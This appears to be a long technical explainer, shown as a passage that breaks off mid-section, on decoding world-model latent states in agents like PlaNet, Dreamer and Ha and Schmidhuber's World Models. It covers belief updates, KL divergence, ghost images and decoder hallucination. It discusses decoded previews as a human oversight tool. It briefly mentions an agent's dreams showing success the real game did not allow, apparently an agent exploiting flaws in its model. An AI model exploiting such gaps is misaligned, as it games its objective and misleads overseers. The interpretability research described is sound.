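# Decoding what a model-based agent expects to see, before and after it observes

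## How a model-based agent forms an expectation, and where a decoder reads it

A model-based agent is a computer program that learns to predict how its situation will change when it acts, and uses those predictions to choose its actions or to practise them. In research, such agents mostly play video games or control simulated robots, with a camera or game image as input. The part that predicts, the *world model*, usually doesn't predict images directly, because they are large and contain much detail irrelevant to the task. An *encoder* network compresses each image, and the world model works on a vector of numbers, the *latent state*, that summarises the situation. A *decoder* is a network that turns this vector, which people can't read directly, into something they can, such as an image, a map or a list of positions and speeds.

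The world model can produce a prediction before each new image arrives and a corrected state afterwards. Decoding both gives one picture of what the agent expected and another of what its state held after the image arrived.

### Belief states and the Bayes filter

An agent can rarely tell what situation it is in from a single image. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) tested their agent PlaNet on a task in which a cart must swing a pole upright in front of a fixed camera. The cart can roll out of the picture, and the image then looks the same wherever the cart is. The right push depends on the cart's position, which an agent that used only the current image could not determine.

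This setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) applied methods from operations research to it in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. The environment has a hidden state $s$. After an action $a$, it moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and produces an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s', a)$. The agent receives only the observations.

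An agent could in principle remember everything it has seen and done, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. It can instead keep a *belief state*, a probability distribution $b(s)$ over the situations it might be in, given its whole history. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) explains that the belief is a sufficient statistic. An agent that has it can forget the history without losing anything that would help it earn reward.

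A *Bayes filter* keeps the belief up to date in two moves. It first pushes the old belief through the dynamics, then reweights the result by how well each state accounts for the new observation:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s) \qquad\qquad b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\, \bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a)\, \bar b(s'')}$$

A lecture from the University of Washington works through this process for a robot at a door. The robot starts with a probability of 0.4 that the door is open. It pulls, and the prediction step raises the probability to 0.74. Then its sensor reads "closed", and the correction step lowers the probability to 0.58. The door is still more likely open than shut because the sensor is fallible. The numbers imply that an open door produces a "closed" reading about half as often as a shut one does. The expectation is 0.74, the belief after the evidence is 0.58,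 and the step between them is the *belief update*.

An agent that learns from pixels cannot compute the exact filter, which requires the true $P$ and $O$ and a sum over every possible state. Learned world models approximate it, usually with a recurrent network, which compresses the history into a vector of memory that it passes from each time step to the next. Avalos and colleagues point out that this compression is not guaranteed to keep the information the agent needs. Their method learns the update rule explicitly, but it needs access to the true state during training.

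### One time step of a recurrent state-space model

The approximation that matters most for decoding is the *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM), which was introduced in PlaNet and adopted in the later Dreamer agents. Its latent state has two parts, a deterministic vector $h_t$ and a random vector $z_t$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes $h_t$ as carrying memory and $z_t$ as capturing uncertainty.

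Hafner and colleagues gave PlaNet's model both a deterministic and a random part because a purely deterministic model can represent only one future, and a purely random one has difficulty retaining information over many steps, since every step adds noise. When they removed either part, performance fell on all six tasks, and without the random part the agent did not learn at all.

One time step runs as follows. (The Dreamer papers write $x_t$ for the observation; $o_t$ is the older notation.)

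1. **Memory.** A recurrent network computes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ from the previous latent state and the action just taken. Nothing from the present observation is in it.
2. **Prior.** A small network, the dynamics predictor, computes $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, a distribution over the random part of the state. This is the counterpart of the 0.74.
3. **Observation.** The image $o_t$ arrives.
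4. **Posterior.** The encoder computes $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, a distribution over the same variable with the image taken into account. This is the counterpart of the 0.58.
5. **Decoding.** The decoder maps $(h_t, z_t)$ to an image through $p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)$. Other small networks read the reward from the same pair.

The decoder can read at two points. Decoding $(h_t, \hat z_t)$, with $\hat z_t$ drawn from the prior, gives the image expected before the observation, and decoding $(h_t, z_t)$, with $z_t$ drawn from the posterior, gives the image after it. The decoder and the memory are the same in both cases, so any difference between the images comes from $z$ alone. Some of that difference may be chance, since two draws from the same prior can decode to different images. Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, avoided this noise with DreamerV3, the third Dreamer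 agent, by taking the most probable value of the current latent state instead of a random draw.

An observation at first corrects only part of the latent state. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, describe this for an RSSM that they trained on a lunar-landing game. In that model, the memory $h_t$ has 256 entries and $z_t$ has 16, and the posterior changes only $z_t$. The image affects the memory one step later, when $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t)$ takes in the corrected $z_t$. The picture decoded after an observation therefore combines new evidence with a memory that does not yet include it. If the memory has the exit on the left and the camera shows a wall there, $z_t$ has to override $h_t$ for the decoded image to be correct. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly treats $h_t$ as the belief the agent holds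 before it sees $o_t$.

An RSSM is looser than the Bayes filter in that it passes on a single draw of $z_t$ rather than the whole distribution, and all later memory builds on that draw.

*NashDreamer* (2026) explains that DreamerV3 takes $z_t$ from the posterior when it trains on real observations and from the prior when it imagines. When Dreamer acts in its environment, its policy network takes $h_t$ and the posterior $z_t$ as input. Acting doesn't require the prior, so an investigator who wants the expected image has to run the dynamics predictor separately. The decoder learns only from posterior states, which is one reason to treat the images it makes from the prior with some caution.

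### The loss that shapes both readings

Training an RSSM means reducing several errors together. The decoder should reconstruct the observation, the reward network should predict the reward, and the prior and posterior should lie close to each other. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_z q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $q$ puts more weight where $p$ put little. With the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. For the robot at the door, where $p$ is the belief before the sensor reading and $q$ the belief after it, the divergence is about 0.06 nats, a small update. A sensor that never erred would have produced a much larger update.

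The sum of reconstruction and KL terms has a justification in probability theory. Ideally one would maximise the probability that the model assigns to the observed image sequence, but that requires an integral over all possible latent states. Hafner and colleagues derived a lower bound that avoids it. Written for an RSSM, and leaving out the reward, it is

$$\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[ \ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big] \Big]$$

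Raising the bound improves the reconstructions and shrinks the updates. In PlaNet, the image term is equivalent to squared pixel error, so the decoder outputs an average image, which limits what the decoded image can show about an uncertain belief.

Later versions split the KL term in two. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), which presents DreamerV2, explains that training can close the gap between prior and posterior by moving either one. Moving the prior improves the predictions, while moving the posterior makes the state more predictable, which early in training would pull good representations toward a poor predictor. DreamerV2 therefore weights the prior's side at 0.8 and the posterior's at 0.2.

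Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, write the DreamerV3 loss for one time step as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, with

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big) \\
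\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward and $c_t$ indicates whether the episode continues. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ holds its argument fixed, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ trains the prior and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ trains the posterior. The floor of 1 nat helps prevent a degenerate solution in which the latent state is trivial to predict because it contains almost no information. Below that floor, the two KL terms provide no gradient, and training concentrates on the prediction loss.

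The pixel loss and the representation loss have opposite effects on the decoded images. The pixel loss trains the latent state to hold information about the observation, and *MuDreamer* (2024) describes everything the decoder reproduces as having to pass through that state. The representation loss trains the latent state to drop detail, especially detail that the memory could not have predicted. Even in a well-trained agent, the image decoded after an observation therefore leaves out some of the camera frame, and what it omits depends partly on a weight that the designers chose.

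The KL divergence also measures how much one observation changed the belief. Benfeghoul and colleagues use it this way and call it information gain. To estimate it for future steps, which have no observation yet, they decoded the prior into an image, fed that image to the encoder as if it came from the camera, and measured the divergence between the resulting posterior and the prior.

### Open-loop rollouts

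The prior at time $t$ predicts only one step ahead, so to predict further, the model has to run on its own output. It starts from a posterior state, applies $f$ to get the next memory, draws $\hat z_{t+1}$ from the prior, and feeds that draw back into $f$ with the next action. Repeating this without new observations to correct the predictions is called an *open-loop rollout*. A person can decode each state in the rollout and watch the result as a video. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 five images from a maze, followed by only the sequence of actions, and decoded its predictions for the next 45 frames.

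Errors can build up along the chain, and the standard loss does little to prevent this because it trains the prior only on single steps. Hafner and colleagues observe that a model with perfect one-step predictions would also predict perfectly over many steps, but that when capacity is limited, the model that best predicts one step ahead may not be the best at predicting many steps ahead. They devised an extra loss for multi-step predictions in latent space. It helped some other models they tried but slightly hurt the RSSM, so the final PlaNet does not use it.

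In PlaNet and DreamerV2, the decoder provides a training signal but plays no part in choosing actions. PlaNet plans with 12-step rollouts and scores them only by the reward it predicts from the latent states. DreamerV2 trains its policy on imagined 15-step rollouts, and because it doesn't decode them into images, Hafner and colleagues could run 2,500 in parallel on one graphics processor. The decoder turns a rollout into images only when a person asks for them.

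### World models that need no image decoder

If the decoder plays no part in decisions, why should the model learn to reconstruct observations? In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) arranges world models by what their latent states must preserve, from everything needed for faithful reconstruction to only what the task requires. Kim argues that reconstruction helps when the agent needs geometry, but hurts when a model of limited capacity uses that capacity on details irrelevant to action. Two families other than the recurrent belief models are designed to avoid this problem.

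*Value-equivalent models* learn to predict only what planning needs: the reward, the value (the total reward to come) and the policy (which actions look promising). The best-known example is MuZero, which plays board games and Atari; Kim places EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 in the same family. In such a model, two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper can share one latent state, provided the same actions earn the same rewards in both. No decoder could then recover the wallpaper from that state. Conversely, Kim stresses that a state good enough to predict future observations may still blur distinctions needed to choose the right action.

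A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) learns to predict its input in encoded form. The encoder turns one part of the input into a vector, a predictor estimates the vector for a missing or future part, and the loss compares that estimate with the encoding of the actual part. Because the loss does not compare pixels, the encoder can drop unpredictable or irrelevant details, such as the flicker of leaves. The estimated and actual vectors seem to correspond to the images decoded before and after an observation. But a plain JEPA does not combine the two vectors into an updated belief, as an RSSM's posterior does, and Kim warns against treating good short-range prediction as evidence that a model tracks a hidden state.

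The categories overlap. *MuDreamer*, for example, keeps most of Dreamer's design but trains it without reconstruction. If an agent has no decoder of its own, a researcher can train one afterwards on the frozen latent states. This *post-hoc decoder* cannot change what the agent represents. A *probe* is a smaller network that reads one chosen fact from the latent state. In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues froze the model and trained small networks to read the simulator's true positions and velocities from its latent states.

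### What the images are for

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives the decoder two purposes, learning and interpretation. Learning gets much more attention in the literature on these agents. The case for interpretation depends on what a developer or supervisor could do with the pictures the decoder produces.

Debugging is the most immediate use. Suppose a robot drives into a table. If the image from the prior lacked the table and the image from the posterior showed it, the first component to check is the dynamics predictor. If neither image showed it, the encoder may have missed the table, or the decoder may be unable to draw tables. If both showed it clearly, the fault is probably in the policy.

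Summary numbers do not allow that kind of diagnosis and can mislead. In Smolyanskiy and Shock's lunar-landing experiments, one world model's validation loss kept improving while the planner that used it landed worse. The planner's smoothed average score peaked at +153 at epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380. Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 statistics computed from the models and the logged data, and none reliably predicted which training runs would collapse. These results are a reason to look inside the model. They also suggest that accurate-looking predictions, decoded or otherwise, are weak evidence that an agent will behave well.

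Explaining an agent's behavior to people who did not build it is a small extension of debugging. A picture of an expected collision can help a passenger understand why a car braked, but a vector of several hundred numbers cannot.

Oversight would go further by having a supervisor look at the expected outcome before the agent acts. This could work with PlaNet, which at every time step tries 1,000 candidate action sequences in its world model, keeps the 100 with the highest predicted reward, and samples new candidates around them. It repeats this ten times, then executes the first action of the averaged result. Rolling out that averaged sequence and decoding it would show where the model predicts the plan will lead, while the supervisor could still object. The preview would soon be out of date, because PlaNet replans after every observation.

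DreamerV3 offers less to inspect because it picks each action directly from its policy network, without looking ahead. One can still roll its policy forward in the world model and decode the result, but the decoded video is a forecast of the agent's behaviour that the agent did not use to choose its action.

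## What a decoded image can say about a belief, in theory

A belief is a distribution over many possible situations, but a decoder usually returns one image. How much that image reveals about the distribution depends largely on the decoder's training loss. For squared pixel error, which was used to train PlaNet's decoder, we can work this out in a few lines of algebra.

### Why squared error produces ghost images

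Let $D(z)$ be the decoded image for a latent state $z$, which for an RSSM means the whole pair $(h_t, z_t)$. Let $m(z) = \mathbb{E}[o \mid z]$ be the average of all the observations that occur together with that latent state. Adding and subtracting $m(z)$ inside the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|o - D(z)\|^2 \mid z\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\|o - m(z)\|^2 \mid z\big] + \|m(z) - D(z)\|^2$$

The cross term in the expansion vanishes because $o - m(z)$ averages to zero. The decoder cannot affect the first term on the right, and it can bring the second to zero only by outputting $m(z)$. The best decoder under squared error therefore outputs the average of all images compatible with the latent state. *FutureWorld* (2026), which presents a predictor for interactive video worlds, applies the same split to future states. There, the first term is the uncertainty that remains given the context, and the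 second is the error in the estimate.

Suppose a ball is behind one of two doors. The agent's evidence supports a probability of 0.7 for the left door and 0.3 for the right, and its latent state stores exactly these probabilities. The decoder has to draw the scene with both doors open. If the ball has brightness 1 and the background 0, the average of the two possible images, weighted by these probabilities, has a ball at 70% brightness on the left and another at 30% on the right.

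A camera would never produce this image, but it minimizes expected squared error. Its expected error, summed over one pixel on each side, is 0.42. A sharp image of the ball on the left has an expected error of 0.6, because it is perfect 70% of the time and wrong at both pixels the other 30%.

A different loss gives a different picture of the same belief. Under absolute error, the best value for each pixel is the median instead of the mean. The median here is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the decoder draws a sharp ball on the left and the image doesn't show the 30% chance that the ball is on the right. Many decoders in practice don't use pure squared error. The image decoder in *VFMF* (Boduljak, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a model that forecasts image features, learns from absolute error plus a measure of perceptual similarity, so one shouldn't expect its output to show probabilities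 as brightness.

### How far a glimpse moves the belief

Before the doors open, the agent sees a shadow under the left one. A shadow would appear there with probability 0.9 if the ball were behind that door and 0.2 if it were behind the other. Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(\text{left}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.7}{0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.63}{0.69} \approx 0.91$$

The left ghost brightens to 91% and the right one fades to 9%. With logarithms to base 2, the size of the update in bits is

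$$\mathrm{KL}[\text{posterior} \,\|\, \text{prior}] = 0.91 \log_2 \frac{0.91}{0.7} + 0.09 \log_2 \frac{0.09}{0.3} \approx 0.19$$

Suppose instead the agent had looked at the right door and seen a shadow, with the two likelihoods swapped. The belief would move to 0.34 for the left and 0.66 for the right, an update of about 0.39 bits. The glimpse is just as reliable, but the update is twice as large because the evidence goes against the expectation.

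The picture after this second glimpse still has two ghosts and looks about as ambiguous as the one before. But the belief has become slightly less certain, with its entropy rising from 0.88 to 0.93 bits. KL measures how much a belief has changed, which a single decoded image can't show.

Comparing the images before and after doesn't fully solve this. A ball with twice the area changes twice as many pixels, while the update stays at 0.19 bits. The update also depends on the starting probability. If the agent had dropped from 0.99 to 0.78 for the left, the ghosts would change by the same 21 percentage points as after the first glimpse, but the update would be about 0.71 bits.

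The absence of a shadow is also evidence. If the agent looks at the left door and sees no shadow, the likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.8, the belief in "left" falls to 0.23, and the update is 0.69 bits. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected information gain from looking at the left door is about 0.35 bits. Benfeghoul and colleagues estimated this kind of quantity for steps that had not happened yet.

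Continuous latent states behave similarly. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, add a random variable to a JEPA that predicts the hidden parts of an image. Its prior depends on the visible part alone, and its posterior on the hidden part too. Both are Gaussian, so the divergence has a closed form, which in one dimension is

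$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2 + (\mu_q - \mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{nats}$$

When the two spreads are equal, this reduces to $(\mu_q - \mu_p)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. A smaller spread means a more confident expectation, and halving it quadruples the update for the same shift in the mean. In this JEPA the posterior exists only during training, because the hidden part is unavailable at test time.

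### Decoding several samples

A ghost image requires one latent state that represents both doors. The random part of an RSSM, $z_t$, can instead represent one door at a time. If the memory $h_t$ holds the odds, about 70% of draws from the prior put the ball on the left and 30% on the right, and each draw decodes to a sharp image. One such image doesn't show the uncertainty, and the most probable value of $z_t$ doesn't either, because it always puts the ball on the left.

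One therefore has to decode many draws and count how many show the ball on the right. With three draws, there is a 34% chance that none do. With 100 draws, the estimate of the 0.3 probability has a standard error of about 0.05.

Which draws a person sees also matters. For one illustration, *Valdi* (2026), which presents a world model with diffusion-based dynamics, generated 100 imagined futures from one starting state and displayed the four that looked least alike. This works well for showing the range of futures a model can produce, but it doesn't show how probable they are. In the ball example, such a selection would make the two doors look about equally likely.

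Averaging the decoded samples produces the ghost image again. Averaging the latent states first and then decoding the result generally gives a different image, because decoders are not linear. The point halfway between the codes for "left" and "right" may decode to a ball in the middle, or it may not correspond to any scene.

A predictor trained with squared error in latent space does this averaging before any decoder is involved. Boduljak and colleagues report that its forecasts become over-smoothed, more so with less context and longer rollouts. *Back to the Features* (2025) also shows a video world model's predictions of image features growing blurrier at longer horizons, where the future is less certain.

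Squared error favors averaged forecasts over sampled ones. In the ball example, a random draw has an expected squared error of 0.84, double that of the ghost image, even though only the draw shows a possible scene. Boduljak and colleagues therefore reported both their sampler's best single sample and an average of its samples. For the average, they combined 32 or 64 sampled futures in feature space and decoded the result, which matches what a squared-error predictor is trained to produce. For simulated colliding objects, they could create 64 true futures per scene by varying the starting speeds. Their sampler beat the averaging predictor by the widest margin when the context was shortest.

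*Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) reports that an averaging predictor's error also grows faster with the horizon than its sampler's, though the sampler was scored on only the closest of three attempts. A supervisor who wants to see an expectation in advance can't pick the closest sample, because that requires knowing what happened.

Diffusion decoders do the sampling themselves. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the latent state, and each run produces one sharp image. If the latent state stores 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, an ideal diffusion decoder would draw the ball on the left in 70% of runs. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses such a decoder with several noise vectors for the same representation. It treats what the images share as information in the representation,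 and what varies as information missing from it.

When the latent state is random and the decoder is a diffusion model, decoded images can vary because of either one. Drawing new values of $z_t$ with the decoder's noise fixed shows the world model's uncertainty. If $z_t$ is fixed and the noise changes instead, the images differ in the details that $z_t$ doesn't determine.

### Information the latent state has lost

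The decoder works only from the latent state, which the agent computed from its history of observations and actions. The *data-processing inequality* states that no step in such a chain can add information about the original situation $s$:

$$I(s;\, \text{decoded image}) \;\le\; I(s;\, \text{latent state}) \;\le\; I(s;\, \text{history})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the decoded position of the ball follows its true position across many new episodes, the latent state must contain that position. But the latent state may still contain the ball's position when the ball is missing from the image.

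The inequality also applies to belief updates. Passing the prior and the posterior through the same decoder cannot increase the divergence between them, so the update in the latent state may be larger than the change visible in the images.

In a decoded image, lost information can look the same as uncertainty. Suppose the agent saw the ball roll behind the left door, but its encoder discarded that fact. If the ball is behind each door equally often in training scenes with the resulting latent state, a squared-error decoder draws a ball at 50% brightness behind each door. It would draw the same image for an agent that never had evidence about the ball's location. The brightness at each location is the frequency of the ball there among training scenes with that latent state. This frequency equals the probability a well-informed observer would assign only if the latent state kept all the relevant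 evidence and the decoder's training data resemble the current situation.

A simple precaution is to decode states for frames the model has just received. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports this check for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. The decoder placed the block consistently but blurred its rotation, in both imagined frames and decoded input frames. Uncertainty about the future can't explain blur in a decoded input frame, so either the latent state or the decoder had lost the angle.

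How much a decoded image can show about a belief depends on the quality of the decoder. *LePlanner* (2026), which studies a controller that plans in a 192-dimensional latent space, reports near-perfect reconstructions on a simple two-room task and treats them as evidence about the world model. On the block-pushing task, the decoder's error was only 3.7 times lower than the error from always outputting the average training image. Those images were good enough to locate the block, but the paper does not treat their blur as evidence about the model.

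*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) makes the same separation quantitatively. It fits a decoder from latent states to physical quantities, using only encodings of real observations, and then freezes it. It measures the decoder's error first on the encoding of the real next observation, then on the model's prediction of that encoding. The first error shows how accurately the decoder can recover the quantities from the real encoding. Subtracting it from the second gives the error added by the prediction, provided that the decoder reads predicted states as well as encoded ones.

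### Details that come from the decoder

A strong image generator needs very little information to produce a convincing picture. Researchers who reconstruct images from brain scans have studied this problem closely because their systems have a similar structure, in which one network translates brain activity into a latent code and a generator turns the code into an image.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested two such systems that used text-guided diffusion models. On a dataset whose test images shared no categories with the training images, the reconstructions still looked realistic but were much less accurate. The systems turned even simple geometric shapes into realistic images that differed greatly from the originals. An older method without a text-guided generator reproduced the shapes faithfully.

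They then destroyed the signal by shuffling the values of each point in the brain scan across the test images. They generated five images from the scrambled data and kept the best match, a selection step that one of the original studies had used, and still obtained convincing reconstructions. They concluded that much of the apparent success came from sorting scans into familiar categories and inventing the rest of the image.

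*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) explains that as a generator depends less on the signal, its output collapses onto a typical image of the inferred category. Similarly, a diffusion decoder trained on kitchens could turn an agent's latent state that contains little more than "kitchen" into a detailed room with a kettle on the stove. If nearly every kitchen in the training data had a kettle, one might appear in every sample. This weakens the rule that features shared across samples must come from the representation.

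Some decoders are designed to add detail. *RoboJEPA* (2026), on a family of robot world models, describes a diffusion decoder that receives features for only one video frame in four and generates the three in between. Some of the smooth motion in its videos therefore comes from the decoder. Weaker decoders can also invent content. The block-pushing paper used a plain convolutional decoder, which drew a distractor block in the wrong place on a lifting task. The paper attributes this error to the decoder hallucinating.

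Realism does not help detect such inventions. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) recommends an identification test, which checks whether a decoded image can be matched to its original among many candidates. Genuine reconstructions are matched correctly about 90% of the time. If the candidates are hard enough to tell apart, spurious reconstructions are matched at close to the chance rate, which is 1% with 100 candidates. The shuffling control also applies to agents. If latent states from unrelated episodes produce images that fit just as well, the images reveal little about this agent's belief.

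### Predicted states that the decoder was not trained on

Dreamer's decoder learns from posterior states, but it has to decode prior states to show what the agent expects. If the two kinds of state occupy different regions of the latent space, the decoder has to extrapolate, and its image may be wrong even when the prediction is good. The problem grows in open-loop rollouts.

*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) measured this on a chaotic equation from physics, whose true future can be computed. It compared a standard model with one that also decoded its own rollouts during training and was trained to reduce the errors. In both models, the predicted states drifted from the encodings of the true states until they were about as far away as the encodings of two unrelated situations. At the same moderate distance from the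 true encoding, the standard decoder's error was 0.38 and the other's was 0.28, so part of the standard model's error came from decoding. The extra training extended accurate forecasts from 3.9 to 7.0 time units, but it also improved the dynamics, and the experiment doesn't separate the two gains. The experiment also covers only one system and uses no camera images. According to the paper, the PlaNet researchers considered a similar loss and judged it too computationally demanding for images.

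Other remedies work on models that are already trained. *Valdi* trains a separate decoder for each encoder on data that the same agent collected, so the training data at least covers the situations this agent gets into. The decoder still learns only from encoded states. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of hierarchical planning, trains its decoder on encoded states and then exposes it to predicted ones.

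Training a decoder on predicted states can hide the agent's mistakes if the target is the image that actually followed. Suppose a world model always predicts the code for "left", but the ball turns out to be on the right 40% of the time. A decoder trained on encoded states draws a full ball on the left, which is what the agent expected. A squared-error decoder trained on predicted states and real outcomes learns to draw a faint ball on each side, at 60% intensity on the left and 40% on the right. That image is a better forecast, but it no longer shows that the agent expected the ball only on the left. The first decoder is therefore better for inspecting expectations, although it is more likely to decode a predicted state incorrectly.

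### Readable states and wrong dynamics

Even a perfect decoder of the current state leaves open whether the agent predicts correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, address this with a definition of a *faithful* latent world model. Let $f$ be the true dynamics, $\hat f$ the learned dynamics, and $r$ the map from a true state to its latent code, by way of an observation and the encoder. The model is faithful if

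$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) \quad \text{for all states } s \text{ and actions } a, \qquad \text{and } r \text{ is injective.}$$

The equation requires the model's prediction from the encoded current state to match the encoding of the actual next state. Injectivity means that no two states share a code. Without it, a model that gave every state the same code would satisfy the equation trivially.

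Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider test the equation by rolling the model forward for $H$ steps and comparing the predicted codes with the encodings of what happened. Their score, *latent rollout consistency* (LRC), is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than predicting the average code. To test whether the code preserves the state, they train decoders to recover the physical quantities from it.

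They show how the two tests can disagree in simulations of the cart-and-pole task, CartPole. These simulations contain no learned model. A planner uses the true simulator to try 50 random action sequences at each decision. The researchers corrupt one part of the system at a time.

When the latent state is the true state and the noise is in the dynamics, decoding remains perfect at every noise level ($R^2 = 1$), while the LRC and the reward fall together as the noise increases. In a second version, an invertible nonlinear function scrambles the state first. A linear decoder then does badly even without noise, a nonlinear one remains perfect throughout, and the reward again follows the LRC. Decoding the current state tests only $r$, so the learned dynamics $\hat f$ can be arbitrarily wrong without affecting the decoding score.

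The third version keeps the dynamics exact and adds noise to the encoder. The LRC collapses because the rollout amplifies small encoding errors, but decoding remains good and the reward can stay high. A low LRC therefore doesn't prove that the dynamics are wrong or that the agent will fail. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recommend looking at latent prediction, decoding and reward together. They found high reward alongside poor latent prediction in trained agents too.

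An accurate image decoded after the observation is therefore no evidence that the image decoded before it was accurate. Checking the agent's predictions requires decoding them and comparing them with what happened.

The definition fits beliefs less well, because it assumes deterministic dynamics and a fixed code for each true state. With the ball behind the left door, a good agent's latent state should store a probability of 0.7 before the glimpse and 0.91 after it, even though the ball hasn't moved. The definition is also stricter than many agents need, since a model fails it by ignoring details such as the wallpaper.

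### What an observer could read from an ideal agent

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how a tester could build a simulated world for an AI agent. It argues that the simulation has to reproduce only the agent's *interface*, meaning the probabilities of its observations given its actions. Many different hidden worlds can produce the same interface.

A *predictive Bayesian belief* is the probability of each hidden state given all earlier actions and outcomes. Each new action and outcome updates it in one step that combines the two moves of the Bayes filter. Rosas and colleagues also define a *postdictive* belief, which includes the current outcome, so the predictive and postdictive beliefs correspond to the prior and posterior of an RSSM. They prove that predictive beliefs themselves form a complete world model. Each belief follows from the previous belief, action and outcome,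 and beliefs that start from the correct distribution reproduce the interface exactly.

Such beliefs can still contain distinctions that make no difference to the agent. Grouping together all histories that lead to the same predictions for every possible course of action removes these distinctions and produces the *ε-transducer*. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging equivalent states reduces every model built only from past information to the ε-transducer. An optimal predictor's beliefs must therefore contain the ε-transducer's distinctions, whatever hidden world the agent uses to represent them.

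In the ball example, if the ball never moves, the probability of "left" is all that matters for predicting its position. A probe that recovered 0.7, then 0.91 or 0.34 after a glimpse, would have read all of it. But without glimpses, the agent would make the same predictions in two different worlds. In one, the ball is already behind a door. In the other, a machine drops it behind a door at the moment of opening, on the left with probability 0.7. An image of the ball waiting behind the left door might reflect something in the latent state or a tendency of the decoder, but nothing the agent could observe would show which world it was in.

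The theorem covers exact prediction, and Rosas and colleagues leave approximate versions to future work, so it describes a trained agent only to the extent that the agent predicts well. They also show that a more compact model can be harder to read. For some interfaces, a model whose states can carry negative "probabilities" is smaller than any ordinary model. Nobody can sample a sequence of situations from such a model, so a decoder would have no definite scenes to draw.

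## Images from decoders trained together with the agent

The simplest way to find out what an agent expects is to run the decoder trained with it and look at the images. Researchers were doing this by 2018, when the images showed a game-playing agent succeeding in ways the real game did not allow.

### World Models and the vanishing fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent from three networks, trained one after another. The vision network, V, is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each 64 × 64 game image into a vector $z$, with 32 numbers for a car-racing game and 64 for the shooting game Doom, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an image. The memory network, M, predicts the next $z$ from the current one, the action and its own memory $h$. The controller, C, is a single linear layer that computes the action from $z$ and $h$. In the racing agent, V has about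 4.3 million parameters, M about 420,000 and C only 867.

M outputs a probability distribution over the next $z$. Ha and Schmidhuber call an open-loop rollout of samples from this distribution a dream. V's decoder turns the sampled vectors into images for people to watch, but the controller works on the vectors, not the images.

Ha and Schmidhuber present V's reconstructions as a way to see the information that the agent receives. The reconstructions show only part of it, because the controller also receives $h$, which V's decoder, unlike an RSSM's, does not use. A controller that received only $z$ averaged 632 ± 251 points in the racing game and wobbled through sharp corners. Adding $h$, which the reconstructions leave out, raised the average to 906 ± 21, enough to solve the task.

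In the Doom task, monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved if the average score is above 750. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the dream, where M also predicted whether the player had died, and then tested it in the real game.

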